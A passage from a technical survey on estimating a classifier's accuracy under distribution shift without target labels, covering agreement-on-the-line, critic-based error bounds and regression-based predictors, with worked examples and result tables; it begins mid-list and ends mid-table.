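1. Compute the agreement rate of every pair of models on the source inputs and on the target inputs.
2. Apply the probit transform to these rates and fit a line with slope a and intercept b.
3. Estimate each model's target accuracy as Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b).

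For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A source accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale, and 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to 88.6%. The true accuracy line gives 87.9%, so the estimate is 0.7 points too high. For CIFAR-10.2, the same calculation gives 87.6% instead of 83.6%, an overestimate of 4 points, even though the agreement line fits almost perfectly.

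ALine-S gives the same estimate to any two models with the same source accuracy, even if one of them behaves strangely on the target. ALine-D also uses each model's own agreement with the others. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting the equation for a pair's agreement from the average of the equations for their accuracies removes the intercept. On the probit scale, this leaves

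average target accuracy = target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement).

Once a is fitted, every term on the right-hand side is known. Each pair of models gives one equation with two unknown accuracies, so three models give three equations in three unknowns. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D solves for the accuracies by least squares.

Suppose three models are each 95% accurate on the source, each pair agrees on 93% of source inputs, and a, fitted on a larger collection of models, is 0.857. On the target, models 2 and 3 agree on 85.5% of inputs, but model 1 agrees with each of them on only 82%. With the CIFAR-10.1 line, ALine-S estimates 88.6% accuracy for all three. ALine-D estimates about 88.5% for models 2 and 3, and 82% for model 1. The lower estimate for model 1 is an improvement if model 1 makes extra mistakes that the other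 two don't. But if models 2 and 3 share a mistake that model 1 avoids, model 1 is the most accurate of the three and ALine-D still gives it the lowest estimate.

In tests by Baek and colleagues, ALine-D's average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on FMoW, slightly lower than ALine-S's. On CIFAR-10.2, both were off by 3.9 points. ALine-D's advantage was larger on shifts without a clear linear trend. On Camelyon17, its error was 5.5 points, compared with 8.3 for ALine-S.

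Both methods need several models. On three shifts, fewer than 15 were usually enough for estimates about as good as those from the full collection. The models can also come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues trained one network and saved a copy every five passes through CIFAR-10. Using only these copies, ALine-D estimated their accuracies on CIFAR-10.1 with an average error of 2.2 points, about twice the error with independently trained models.

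Jiang and colleagues' earlier theorem that disagreement equals error does not explain these results. The theorem concerns repeated runs of one training procedure, but the linear trend also includes pairs of models with different architectures and pairs of copies from one run. For most of these pairs, agreement differs from accuracy on both the source and target data.

### A theory of the matching slopes

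In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) worked out when such a line must appear in a much simpler kind of model, the random features model. This is a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second is trained. Here the models predict a number instead of a class, and their disagreement is the average squared difference between their predictions. The inputs follow a normal distribution whose covariance differs between source and target. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input features and first-layer units all grow in fixed proportions.

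For pairs of models with independent first-layer weights, only one term in the disagreement formula depends on width, provided the width exceeds the number of training examples and training uses no regularization penalty. This term appears in both the source and target formulas, with its own constant multiplier in each. Source and target disagreement therefore change in a fixed ratio as the width varies, so they fall on a straight line. The line for prediction error has the same slope.

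However, the intercepts can differ, which conflicts with the close match that Baek and colleagues observed. If the same happened with classifiers, every ALine estimate would be off by a constant on the probit scale. ALine-D would not avoid this, because its derivation also assumes equal intercepts. FMoW may be a mild example, with slopes of 0.952 and 0.954 but intercepts of −0.163 and −0.121. For a model with 60% source accuracy, the difference raises the estimate from 53.1% to 54.8%.

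With a regularization penalty, the linear trend is only approximate. The trend does not hold if the width is smaller than the number of training examples, or if two models share their first-layer weights and differ only in their training data. In the second case, two terms in the formula change with the width at different rates.

### How far to trust the built-in check

Users can compute R² for the agreement line without labels. Baek and colleagues present this as a check on the method, because if agreement rates do not form a line, accuracies probably don't either, and the estimates are unreliable. In all eight shifts in the table, the R² values for agreement and accuracy are either both above 0.95 or both below 0.75, though this is an observed pattern, not a theorem. CIFAR-10.2 passes the check with an R² of 0.996, but its estimates are still off by about 4 points.

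The check can fail completely when only the labels change, such as under a stricter rule for what counts as pneumonia. Every agreement rate stays the same, so the agreement line has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and a perfect fit, and ALine-S predicts no change in accuracy.

Lee, Moniri and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real images. They trained random features models of different widths and measured disagreement and prediction error on corrupted photographs and on Camelyon17. Disagreement followed a clear line on every dataset, but prediction error did not, especially on Camelyon17 and on Tiny ImageNet-C, a set of small corrupted ImageNet images. They attribute the mismatch to changes in how labels depend on inputs, which disagreement cannot reflect. Baek and colleagues had found no clear agreement line on Camelyon17, but they used 269 networks of ten types. Whether a shift passes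 the check may therefore depend on which models one compares.

The accuracy line can also be misleading. Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, trained models on California census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They first wrote each record as text and used a language model to convert the text into a list of numbers. Many models trained on these numbers predicted the same class for everyone, so their accuracy in each place equaled the share of people in that class. In one comparison with Puerto Rico, 62% of the models fell on this one point. This raised R², although the remaining models showed no clear line. Models that all predict one class would also distort the agreement line, since they agree on every input in both places. They are easy to find without labels because each makes the same prediction for every input.

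On other data the accuracy line slopes downward. According to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), this can happen when models fit noisy training labels perfectly and many input features are irrelevant to the task. ALine could still work if agreement followed the same downward line, but Baek and colleagues left negative trends for future study. Spurious features can also make the trend nonlinear.

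In a larger test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied ten estimators to 1,444 models and 29 datasets. It measured how well each estimator ranked models by target accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. The method based on agreement-on-the-line scored 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.859 on FMoW. It scored 0.508 on iWildCam and −0.637 on Camelyon17, where the model with the highest estimate was probably one of the worse ones. These scores include datasets on which agreement rates may not have formed a line, so they test the method without its check for linearity.

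### Neural networks and fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues also tested linear classifiers, random forests, nearest-neighbor methods and several other kinds of model. On the foggy CIFAR-10 images, the accuracies of all these models lay on the same line as those of neural networks. Agreement rates within the other families sometimes formed a line as well, but its slope and intercept did not match those of the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks are different.

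One plausible reason is that networks trained from scratch make more varied mistakes on the target. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, so agreement must fall by a similar amount for the lines to match. Simpler models trained on the same data may keep making the same mistakes as each other, which would keep their agreement high.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) studied this problem in foundation models, where it seems more likely to arise. Fine-tuning trains such a model briefly on a particular task, so fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights and may stay very similar. Saxena and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights of the new output layer, the order of the training examples, or the 10% of examples used to train each copy. Only random output layers reliably produced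 matching lines. In the other two cases, agreement fell too little from source to target, so ALine tended to overestimate accuracy.

The table gives ALine-D's errors as a percentage of the true value, so an estimate of 55% for a true accuracy of 50% counts as a 10% error. The models for CIFAR-10-C were linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image features, and the other models were small language models. The questions were about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts, and SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another.

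| What differed between copies | CIFAR-10-C | Amazon questions | Reddit questions | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial output layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Linear classifiers on CLIP features also produced matching lines, so the lines are not unique to models trained as neural networks. Earlier linear classifiers used raw pixels, so the features seem to matter as well as the type of classifier.

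ALine can use fine-tuned copies of different language models together. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, and the models' accuracies and agreement rates followed matching lines. Mixing different pretrained models may not work for image models, because earlier research found that different pretraining can put them on different accuracy lines. ALine failed for models used without any fine-tuning.

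In their final comparison, Saxena and colleagues excluded shifts on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less. ALine-D's relative error was then 5.4% on the remaining CIFAR-10-C corruptions and 2.0% on CIFAR-10.1. It was 14.3% on FMoW and 12.7 to 17.8% on Office-Home, even though the agreement lines on these shifts also had an R² above 0.95. At a true accuracy of 60%, a relative error of 14.3% is almost 9 percentage points.

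### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabeled target inputs as they arrive. One method, TENT, changes a network's batch-normalization layers, which rescale its internal signals. It replaces the means and variances stored during training with those of the current inputs, then adjusts the layers to make the predictions more confident. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* found that such methods often restore the linear trend where it is missing. On Camelyon17, the trend's R² rose from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement.

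The estimates then describe the adapted model and not the original one. The table shows the effect of TENT, with all values in percentage points:

| Target data | Model's error before | Model's error after | ALine-D's error before | ALine-D's error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 31.4 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 59.0 | 41.1 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 80.4 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
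| Camelyon17 | 34.1 | 14.4 | 13.5 | 2.3 |
| iWildCam | 50.3 | 47.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The theorem by Miller and colleagues suggests why accuracy follows a linear trend after TENT. It requires a shift that rescales the class means and covariances without changing their direction or shape. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the features just before the output layer were far from meeting this condition before TENT. TENT raised the cosine similarity between source and target, which is 1 for identical directions, from 0.69 to 0.99 for the class means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The slope predicted from the remaining change in scale was 0.75, close to the observed 0.78. This explains the linear trend in accuracy, but no comparable theorem explains why agreement follows the same line.

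On ImageNet images with one type of noise, the models lay close to a line after adaptation even though their accuracy was still about 40 points lower than on the source data. The line therefore does not appear merely because adaptation removes the drop in accuracy.

Adaptation does not always help. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line had an R² of 0.46 after a method that changes only the final classification layer, compared with 0.99 after one that updates the batch-normalization statistics. Networks without batch normalization also improved less consistently. On the census records, Mattioli and colleagues found that neither TENT nor FTAT, an adaptation method designed for tabular data, strengthened the accuracy line.

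## Upper bounds on error from a model trained to disagree

An estimate that is right on average may still be too high for a particular shift. Suppose a hospital will use a tumor classifier only if its accuracy there is at least 75%. An estimate of 80% that is typically off by 7 points leaves a real chance that the true accuracy is too low. A reliable upper bound of 24% on the error would show that accuracy is at least 76%, which meets the hospital's requirement, even if the bound were loose and the true accuracy were 88%.

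Ordinary estimators also tend to overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the overestimates from average confidence, ATC and confidence optimal transport (COT) grew as true accuracy fell, so these methods were least reliable when users most needed a warning.

### Bounds based on divergence

Bounds on target error are older than most of these estimators. The best known come from work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in 2006 and 2010. They apply to every classifier h in a chosen family, such as all networks of one design:

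target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

D is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on target inputs and how often they disagree on source inputs. It equals the HΔH-divergence up to a constant factor. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

D can be large just because source and target inputs look different. For example, the network that could tell NIH X-rays from Mount Sinai ones would agree with a network that always answers "NIH" on almost every NIH image and disagree with it on almost every Mount Sinai image. D would then be close to 100 points, and the bound would allow an error of about 100%, although the pneumonia model did only somewhat worse at Mount Sinai.

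Rosenfeld and Garg add that such a bound has to cover every classifier in the family, but a user cares about only one. Searching over all pairs of classifiers is also usually infeasible, and λ depends on the missing target labels.

### The critic bound

Rosenfeld and Garg keep the idea of comparing disagreement on source and target, but fix one member of the pair to be the tested model, h. They define the disagreement discrepancy of h and another classifier h′ as

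Δ(h, h′) = disagreement rate on target − disagreement rate on source.

If h′ is the true labeling, y\*, each disagreement is an error of the tested model. Therefore

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y\*).

This is true by definition. If the source error is 10% and the target error is 30%, then Δ(h, y\*) is 20 points. Nobody can compute it without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic, h′, to make Δ(h, h′) as large as possible, and assume that

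Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, h′).

The target error is then at most the source error plus the critic's discrepancy.

In the example of clear and shadowed scans, the model's source error is 25%, and shadowed scans make up 35% of the source and 50% of the target. If the critic's only input is the type of scan, it maximizes the discrepancy by agreeing with the model on clear scans and disagreeing on shadowed ones. This gives a discrepancy of 15 points and an error bound of 40%. The true error was 34% under label shift and 22.5% under covariate shift, so the bound holds in both cases, and the user need not know which shift occurred. The bound would fail if every prediction on the target were wrong.

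For a neural network, the method has four steps:

1. Run the source and target inputs through the tested network, and record either its logits or its features, the internal signals just before the last layer.
2. Train a linear classifier on these numbers, as the critic, to predict the same class as the tested model on source inputs and a different class on target inputs.
3. Repeat this from several random starting points and with several settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
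4. Add its discrepancy to the model's source error, plus an allowance for chance.

The critic, which need not be accurate, represents a labeling that roughly matches the model's predictions on the source data but would give the model a high error on the target data.

Restricting the critic to linear functions is essential. An unrestricted critic could disagree wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source, so its discrepancy would only measure how easily the two datasets can be told apart. For the X-rays, it would again be close to 100 points. The restriction lowers the upper bound on error, but the true labels may have a larger discrepancy than a linear critic can reach.

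### Is the assumption plausible?

The main argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to find labels on which this particular model fails, while the true labels aren't chosen that way, so even a simple critic should find a worse labeling than the true one. Rosenfeld and Garg note that if natural shifts were worst cases, models would have 0% target accuracy, which hardly ever happens. They also cite evidence that a linear classifier on a network's existing features can do well under distribution shift. The true labeling may therefore be close to one that a linear critic could represent. If it were exactly linear, the best linear critic would, by definition, have at least as large a discrepancy as the true labeling.

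However, the assumption is nearly the same claim as the bound. Subtracting the source error from both sides of the bound leaves Δ(h, y\*) ≤ Δ(h, h′), so the derivation does not reduce the problem to something a user could check without labels. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this but argue that the assumption is still useful because it is simple enough to reason about, and one can sometimes predict when it will fail. That is harder for the assumption behind ATC.

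The equivalence also lets researchers test the assumption once they have target labels. If the bound exceeds the measured error by a wide enough margin, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, so the assumption must have held. Rosenfeld and Garg allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation and used only shifts with at least 500 target examples. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of these shifts when the critic used features, and for 25.7% when it used logits. The test was inconclusive for the other shifts. With 1,000 examples on each side, the margin has to be at least 23.5 points, so a valid but tight bound cannot pass. This probably explains why the test confirmed the assumption more often with features, which give looser bounds.

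The argument also requires the labeling rule to stay the same. If a stricter definition of pneumonia changes 10% of the labels but none of the X-rays, every critic has a discrepancy of zero. The bound is then just the source error, but the true error may be 10 points higher. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) gives a more general version that adds λ back to the bound. In this example, λ would be at least 10 points, enough to cover the difference, but computing it requires target labels, so Mishra and Liu set it to zero in practice.

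### The allowance for finite samples

With n_S labeled source examples and n_T target inputs, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, given the assumption, if one adds

√( (n_S + 4n_T) log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) ).

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01, and the allowance is:

| Source examples | Target inputs | Allowance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.7 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5.7 |
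| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.4 |

With 1,000 source examples and 1,000 target inputs, the error bound for the scans would rise from 40% to 50.7%. Extra source examples help more than extra target inputs because the calculation uses source data twice, to measure the model's error and the critic's disagreement. Unlike target inputs, however, source examples need labels. Even with unlimited source data, the allowance is at least 18.4 points when there are only 68 target inputs, as in some BREEDS shifts.

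### Results on 11 image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, FMoW, Camelyon17, Office-Home and four from BREEDS. They trained some networks on source data alone and others with methods that also use unlabeled target inputs. Two of these methods, DANN and CDAN, are domain-adversarial, meaning they train the network to produce features that a second network cannot use to tell source inputs from target inputs. They gave the other estimators the advantage of temperature scaling.

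In the table, "DA" means domain-adversarial training and "other" means all other training. The last two columns give each method's average overestimate on the shifts where it overestimated accuracy. MAE and overestimates are in percentage points.

| Method | MAE, other | MAE, DA | Coverage, other | Coverage, DA | Overestimate, other | Overestimate, DA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 10.8 | 12.2% | 1.7% | 11.8 | 10.9 |
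| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 10.9 | 16.7% | 1.7% | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 8.4 | 30.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| COT | 6.9 | 8.1 | 25.6% | 18.3% | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Critic bound, features | 28.1 | 19.2 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Critic bound, logits | 15.0 | 9.4 | 98.9% | 75.0% | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Critic bound, logits, no allowance | 8.3 | 6.4 | 75.6% | 41.7% | 7.2 | 8.9 |

Without domain-adversarial training, the logit version failed only once in 90 cases, by 0.1 points, which fits the intended failure rate of 1%. However, the bound was typically about 15 points from the true accuracy, so a model that was 85% accurate might get a lower bound of only 70%. The feature version never failed but was almost twice as loose. Dropping the allowance for chance gave an MAE close to that of ATC and COT, with much higher coverage, but the result is then an estimate rather than a bound.

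A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract a fixed margin from an ordinary accuracy estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the margin that gave a desired coverage on all but one of the datasets, then applied it to the remaining one. When they aimed for 95% coverage, ATC and COT both reached 94.4%, with MAEs of 15.0 and 14.0 points. A fixed margin is therefore nearly as good as the critic bound on coverage and MAE. However, the remaining overestimates averaged 8.8 points for ATC and 6.5 for COT, so the critic bound is better for a user who fears rare, large mistakes. It also needs no labeled data from other shifts.

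The critic's inputs determine how cautious the bound is. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried giving the critic only the directions in which the features vary most. As they used fewer directions, the bounds became tighter, and eventually many were wrong. A sign of this was that an overly restricted critic learned slowly and erratically to agree with the model on source data. They scored this by taking the highest agreement reached and dividing it by the sum of the first epoch's agreement and the size of every later rise or fall up to that peak. Agreement of 80, 90 and then 95% gives 95/(80 + 10 + 5) = 1, while 80, 70 and then 90% gives 90/(80 + 10 + 20) = 0.82. The score was roughly linearly related to how loose the bound was. Since it needs no target labels, users can decide how low a score to accept, trading some safety for a tighter bound.

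### Why domain-adversarial training undermines the bound

A critic with a large discrepancy Δ can also be used to detect target inputs. Guessing "target" wherever the critic and the tested model disagree, and "source" wherever they agree, is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2 on an equal mix of source and target inputs. For a discrepancy of 50 points, this is 75%. Domain-adversarial training tries to remove the information in the features that such a detector would use, so it also keeps the discrepancy of every simple critic small.

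It does not force the true labels to have a small discrepancy. As with the feature matching of Chuang and colleagues, the network may map target cats to the same features as source dogs. The source and target features then look alike, no linear critic achieves a large discrepancy, and the bound is low even though many predictions are wrong. This is why coverage with logits fell from 98.9% to 75.0%, although the intended failure rate was still 1%. The lower MAE in that column therefore does not show that the bound works better on these models.

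Users can foresee this failure, since they usually know how a model was trained. On these datasets, the feature version still had 100% coverage on the domain-adversarial models, but the argument against the assumption applies to features as well.

### Inputs that occur in both distributions

Mishra and Liu argue that the critic can be too pessimistic when source and target data overlap, because it is trained to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree on similar target inputs. On thousands of small synthetic datasets, they found that as the overlap grew, critics began to disagree with the model even on source data.

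To address this, they train a source-versus-target classifier, as in importance weighting, and multiply each target input's disagreement loss by the classifier's predicted probability that the input came from the target. An input that occurs only in the target keeps its full weight, and one that is equally common in both gets half. The weighted loss therefore rewards the critic less for disagreeing where the source and target overlap.

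This also assumes that, within the overlap, the tested model's errors contribute no more to its target error than to its source error. Mishra and Liu argue that a model trained on plenty of source examples of some kind should do about as well on target examples of that kind. But the mix of inputs within the overlap can still change. With exact weights, an unrestricted critic should disagree only on inputs that are at least 1.6 times as common in the target as in the source. Shadowed scans are only 1.43 times as common, so the critic would agree with the model everywhere, and the error bound would be the source error of 25%. That bound holds under covariate shift, where the true error is 22.5%, but fails under label shift, where it is 34%. It would also fail under covariate shift if clear scans, on which the model is wrong more often, rose from 65% to 80% of the inputs, because the error would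 then be 27.5%.

Mishra and Liu repeated the earlier tests on ten of the 11 image datasets, leaving out Camelyon17, again with 99% intended confidence:

| Critic's inputs | Training | Original MAE | Original coverage | Overlap-aware MAE | Overlap-aware coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | Other | 15.3 | 98.9% | 11.9 | 93.4% |
| Logits | Domain-adversarial | 8.8 | 75.0% | 7.4 | 73.3% |
| Features | Other | 28.4 | 100% | 25.4 | 98.9% |
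| Features | Domain-adversarial | 18.9 | 100% | 16.6 | 93.3% |

The new bounds were tighter in every comparison but failed more often. With logits and no domain-adversarial training, they overestimated accuracy in 6.6% of cases, far more than the intended 1%. The overestimates averaged only 2.9 points, so the method may suit users who can tolerate small violations. Mishra and Liu suspect that the source-versus-target classifier sometimes causes the method to overestimate the overlap.

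They also tried one language task, using online comments from CivilComments. The target contained the comments labeled as mentioning Black people, and the source contained the rest. The model was about 75% accurate on the source and 65% on the target. The original method gave a lower bound of about 58% on target accuracy, and the overlap-aware method gave about 63%.

### Training losses that miss the largest discrepancy

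Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, raise the opposite concern, that critics may disagree too little and make the error bound too low. Disagreement is a count, which gradient-based training cannot optimize directly, so researchers train the critic with a smooth loss. A loss is Bayes consistent if minimizing it also maximizes the true discrepancy, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. Marchant and colleagues prove that neither Rosenfeld and Garg's loss nor one from a method for detecting harmful shifts is consistent when there are more than two classes.

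To maximize the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with the model on every input that is more common in the target than in the source. Suppose that there are ten classes and the critic currently gives all of them the same logit. On source inputs, the standard cross-entropy loss pushes the logit of the model's class up with a strength of one minus that class's probability, or 0.9. On target inputs, the disagreement loss is

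log(1 + exp(s_y − average of the other logits)),

where s_y is the logit of the model's class. When all logits are equal, it pushes s_y down with a strength of only 0.5. The critic therefore starts to disagree only when an input is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common in the target. For inputs between 1 and 1.8 times as common, it agrees when it should disagree. With two classes both strengths are 0.5 and the problem disappears, while with many classes the threshold approaches 2.

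Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability that the critic gives to the model's predicted class. They state that this loss is consistent for any number of classes, but their proof assumes that p_y must be above one half whenever the critic agrees with the model, which need not be true with more than two classes. For example, if an input is 1.25 times as common in the target as in the source, the combined loss is lowest when p_y is 0.44, however the critic divides the remaining 0.56. If it divides this evenly among nine other classes, each gets 0.06, and the critic still agrees with the model although it should disagree. The proof that the earlier losses are inconsistent does not depend on this assumption.

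The corrected loss did better in practice. Marchant and colleagues repeated the experiments of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of natural shift and model. In almost 80% of them, the corrected loss gave the larger discrepancy. Since the true maximum is at least as large as any discrepancy found, the larger value is closer to it. On models with domain-adversarial training, the corrected loss reduced the number of failed bounds from 13 to 6. With either loss, the bounds still failed more often than intended when the intended failure rate was very low.

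A larger discrepancy also makes the bound looser. Marchant and colleagues trained new models for a separate experiment on adversarially chosen target data, and also report the bounds for the unaltered data. Over the 17 pairs of source and target datasets, the true error averaged 39%, the original bound 71% and the corrected one 80%. The corrected bound was 100% for seven pairs, including all three from Office-Home, while the original bound was 100% for three. The corrected bound was still too low on the unseen subclasses of one BREEDS dataset, where it was 44.2% and the true error was 46.5%. The original bound there was 48.4%. Each bound comes from a single run, so individual results are noisy.

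## Dataset statistics and proxy tasks as predictors of accuracy

Most of the estimators described so far convert confidence or disagreement into accuracy by a fixed rule. Other methods learn the conversion from labeled datasets with other shifts. They compute a score for each dataset without using its labels, then fit a regression, usually linear, that predicts the model's true accuracy from the score. They estimate accuracy on the target data by applying the regression to its score.

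Guillory and colleagues did this with the drop in average confidence. The scores below instead use the network's internal features, a second task, the effect of retraining, or the pattern of predictions across classes.

### Distance between source and target features

Labeled datasets with many different shifts are rare, so Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, made their own. They took labeled images held out of training, cut out each object, and pasted it onto a patch of an unrelated photograph. They then applied three of six transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. The object stays the same, so its label is still valid. They repeated this with other photographs and transformations to make 3,000 synthetic datasets of handwritten digits and 1,600 of everyday objects.

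Their score is the Fréchet distance between the network's features on source and target inputs:

‖μ_S − μ_T‖² + Tr( Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_S Σ_T)^½ ).

Here μ is the average feature vector, Σ is the feature covariance matrix, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Across the synthetic datasets, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91.

However, a large distance does not always mean low accuracy. With a single feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose two equally common classes are centered at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model separates them at zero. The model is right on 97.7% of inputs. If a shift moves the centers to −3 and 3, accuracy rises to 99.9%. If it moves them to about −0.85 and 0.85, accuracy falls to 80%. The distance is about 0.86 in both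 cases, so a regression on distance alone cannot predict both accuracies correctly.

The tests on real datasets gave a similar result. Deng and Zheng compared a straight-line fit with a small neural network that also received the average features and a compressed form of their covariance. The table shows accuracies in percent. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, USPS contains handwritten digits from mail, and the other three datasets contain everyday objects.

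| | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Line | 26.3 | 50.1 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.2 |
| Neural network | 27.5 | 64.1 | 87.8 | 89.4 | 91.8 |

Caltech's photographs have plain backgrounds, which makes them easy to classify but very different from the cluttered training photographs. The line therefore underestimated accuracy by almost 14 points. The neural network was off by only 4 points, perhaps because some of its synthetic datasets also combined plain backgrounds with high accuracy. The network needed far more synthetic datasets than the line, which worked well with 50.

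### Accuracy at predicting rotations

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2021), in *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy*, used a network's accuracy at predicting image rotation to estimate its classification accuracy. They jointly trained two output layers, one to predict the object's class and one to predict how far the image had been turned (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). Measuring rotation accuracy on the target images needs no human labels, because whoever turns the images knows the correct angles.

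Both output layers use the same features, so a shift that damages the features should reduce both accuracies. On synthetic versions of three image collections, the two accuracies had a correlation of at least 0.88. A line fitted to synthetic datasets then estimated accuracy on Pascal, Caltech and ImageNet with a root-mean-square error of 2.7 points. The estimates were less accurate on USPS (53.1%, against a true accuracy of 65.5%) and CIFAR-10.1 (91.9%, against 88.2%). The network tested on CIFAR-10.1 was about 94.7% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the method predicted less than half of the actual drop.

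Learning to predict rotations did not make the network worse at classification. Learning to solve jigsaw puzzles, another task whose labels can be generated automatically, lowered its accuracy by about two points. But the rotation layer must be in the network from the start of training, so a hospital could not use this method on a finished model from a supplier. The method also fails for objects such as balls, which look much the same at any rotation.

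### Retraining on the model's own predictions

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, measure how far a network's weights move when it learns from the tested model's predictions:

1. Label the target inputs with the tested model's predictions.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original pretrained network on these labels.
3. Fine-tune another fresh copy on the same number of labeled source examples.
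4. Compute the Euclidean distance between the two copies' weights, called the projection norm. A larger distance predicts a higher error.

A tiny linear model shows what this can add to the model's outputs. Suppose the correct answer is the sum of two features, but the only training example is (1, 0), with the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0), so the model ignores the second feature. For a target input (1, σ), it outputs 1 whatever σ is. Refitting the model to its own output gives:

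| σ | Model's output | Correct answer | Refitted weights | Distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.89 |

The error grows with σ while the output stays the same, so no score based only on outputs could detect the growth. The distance does grow, but only because there are fewer target inputs than weights, as is usual for large networks. With a second target input in a different direction, refitting would return exactly (1, 0), and the distance would be zero.

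In the paper's experiments, the projection norm predicted error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images with an R² of 0.972, compared with 0.939 for ATC. When the task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its R² on shifted data was only 0.60, still higher than ATC's 0.52. Its errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the confidence-based methods, so averaging it with ATC improved the estimates slightly. It needs a fairly large target sample. On CIFAR-100, its R² fell from 0.94 with 1,000 inputs to 0.47 with 100. It also tends to overestimate error under label shift, since the weights can change even when the new mix of classes doesn't make the task harder.

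Retraining a network for every target dataset is slow. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, compute only the gradient with which retraining would begin. They label each target input with the predicted class if the confidence is above 0.5, and with a random class otherwise. They then compute the average cross-entropy loss and its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights. The score is the size of this gradient,

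( Σ |g_i|^p )^(1/p), with p = 0.3,

where the g_i are its entries. A large gradient means that the weights would have to change a lot to fit the target data, which suggests low accuracy.

For one input with features x, the gradient for the assigned class's weights is −(1 − s)x, where s is the model's probability for that class. So a prediction with confidence 0.9 contributes 0.1 times its features. If the confidence is 0.4 and the input gets a random label to which the model gives probability 0.2, the factor is 0.8. Random labels therefore enlarge the gradient for uncertain inputs, which the method treats as likely errors. With two classes, confidence is never below 0.5, so the method never uses random labels on a task like tumor detection. A confident mistake also produces a small gradient, so Xie and colleagues assume a well-calibrated model.

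The gradient score's average R² was 0.97 on CIFAR-10-C and above 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but only 0.61 on Office-31. The fit on natural shifts was much worse without the random labels.

### Confidence and spread across classes

The softmax outputs for a target dataset form a prediction matrix, with one row per input and one column per class. Average confidence does not reflect how the predictions are distributed across classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (*Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, 2023) observed that networks tend to assign most inputs to a few classes under a severe shift. On corrupted ImageNet images, how evenly the predictions were spread across classes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy for each of four networks.

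To measure confidence and spread together, they use the nuclear norm, the sum of the prediction matrix's singular values. These describe how strongly the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If all rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. For n inputs and k classes, the normalized score is

‖P‖\* / √( min(n, k) · n ),

which is at most 1.

Take two models that each classify four inputs into two classes, always with confidence 0.9. One predicts each class twice, and the other has collapsed onto the first class:

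| | Evenly split | Collapsed |
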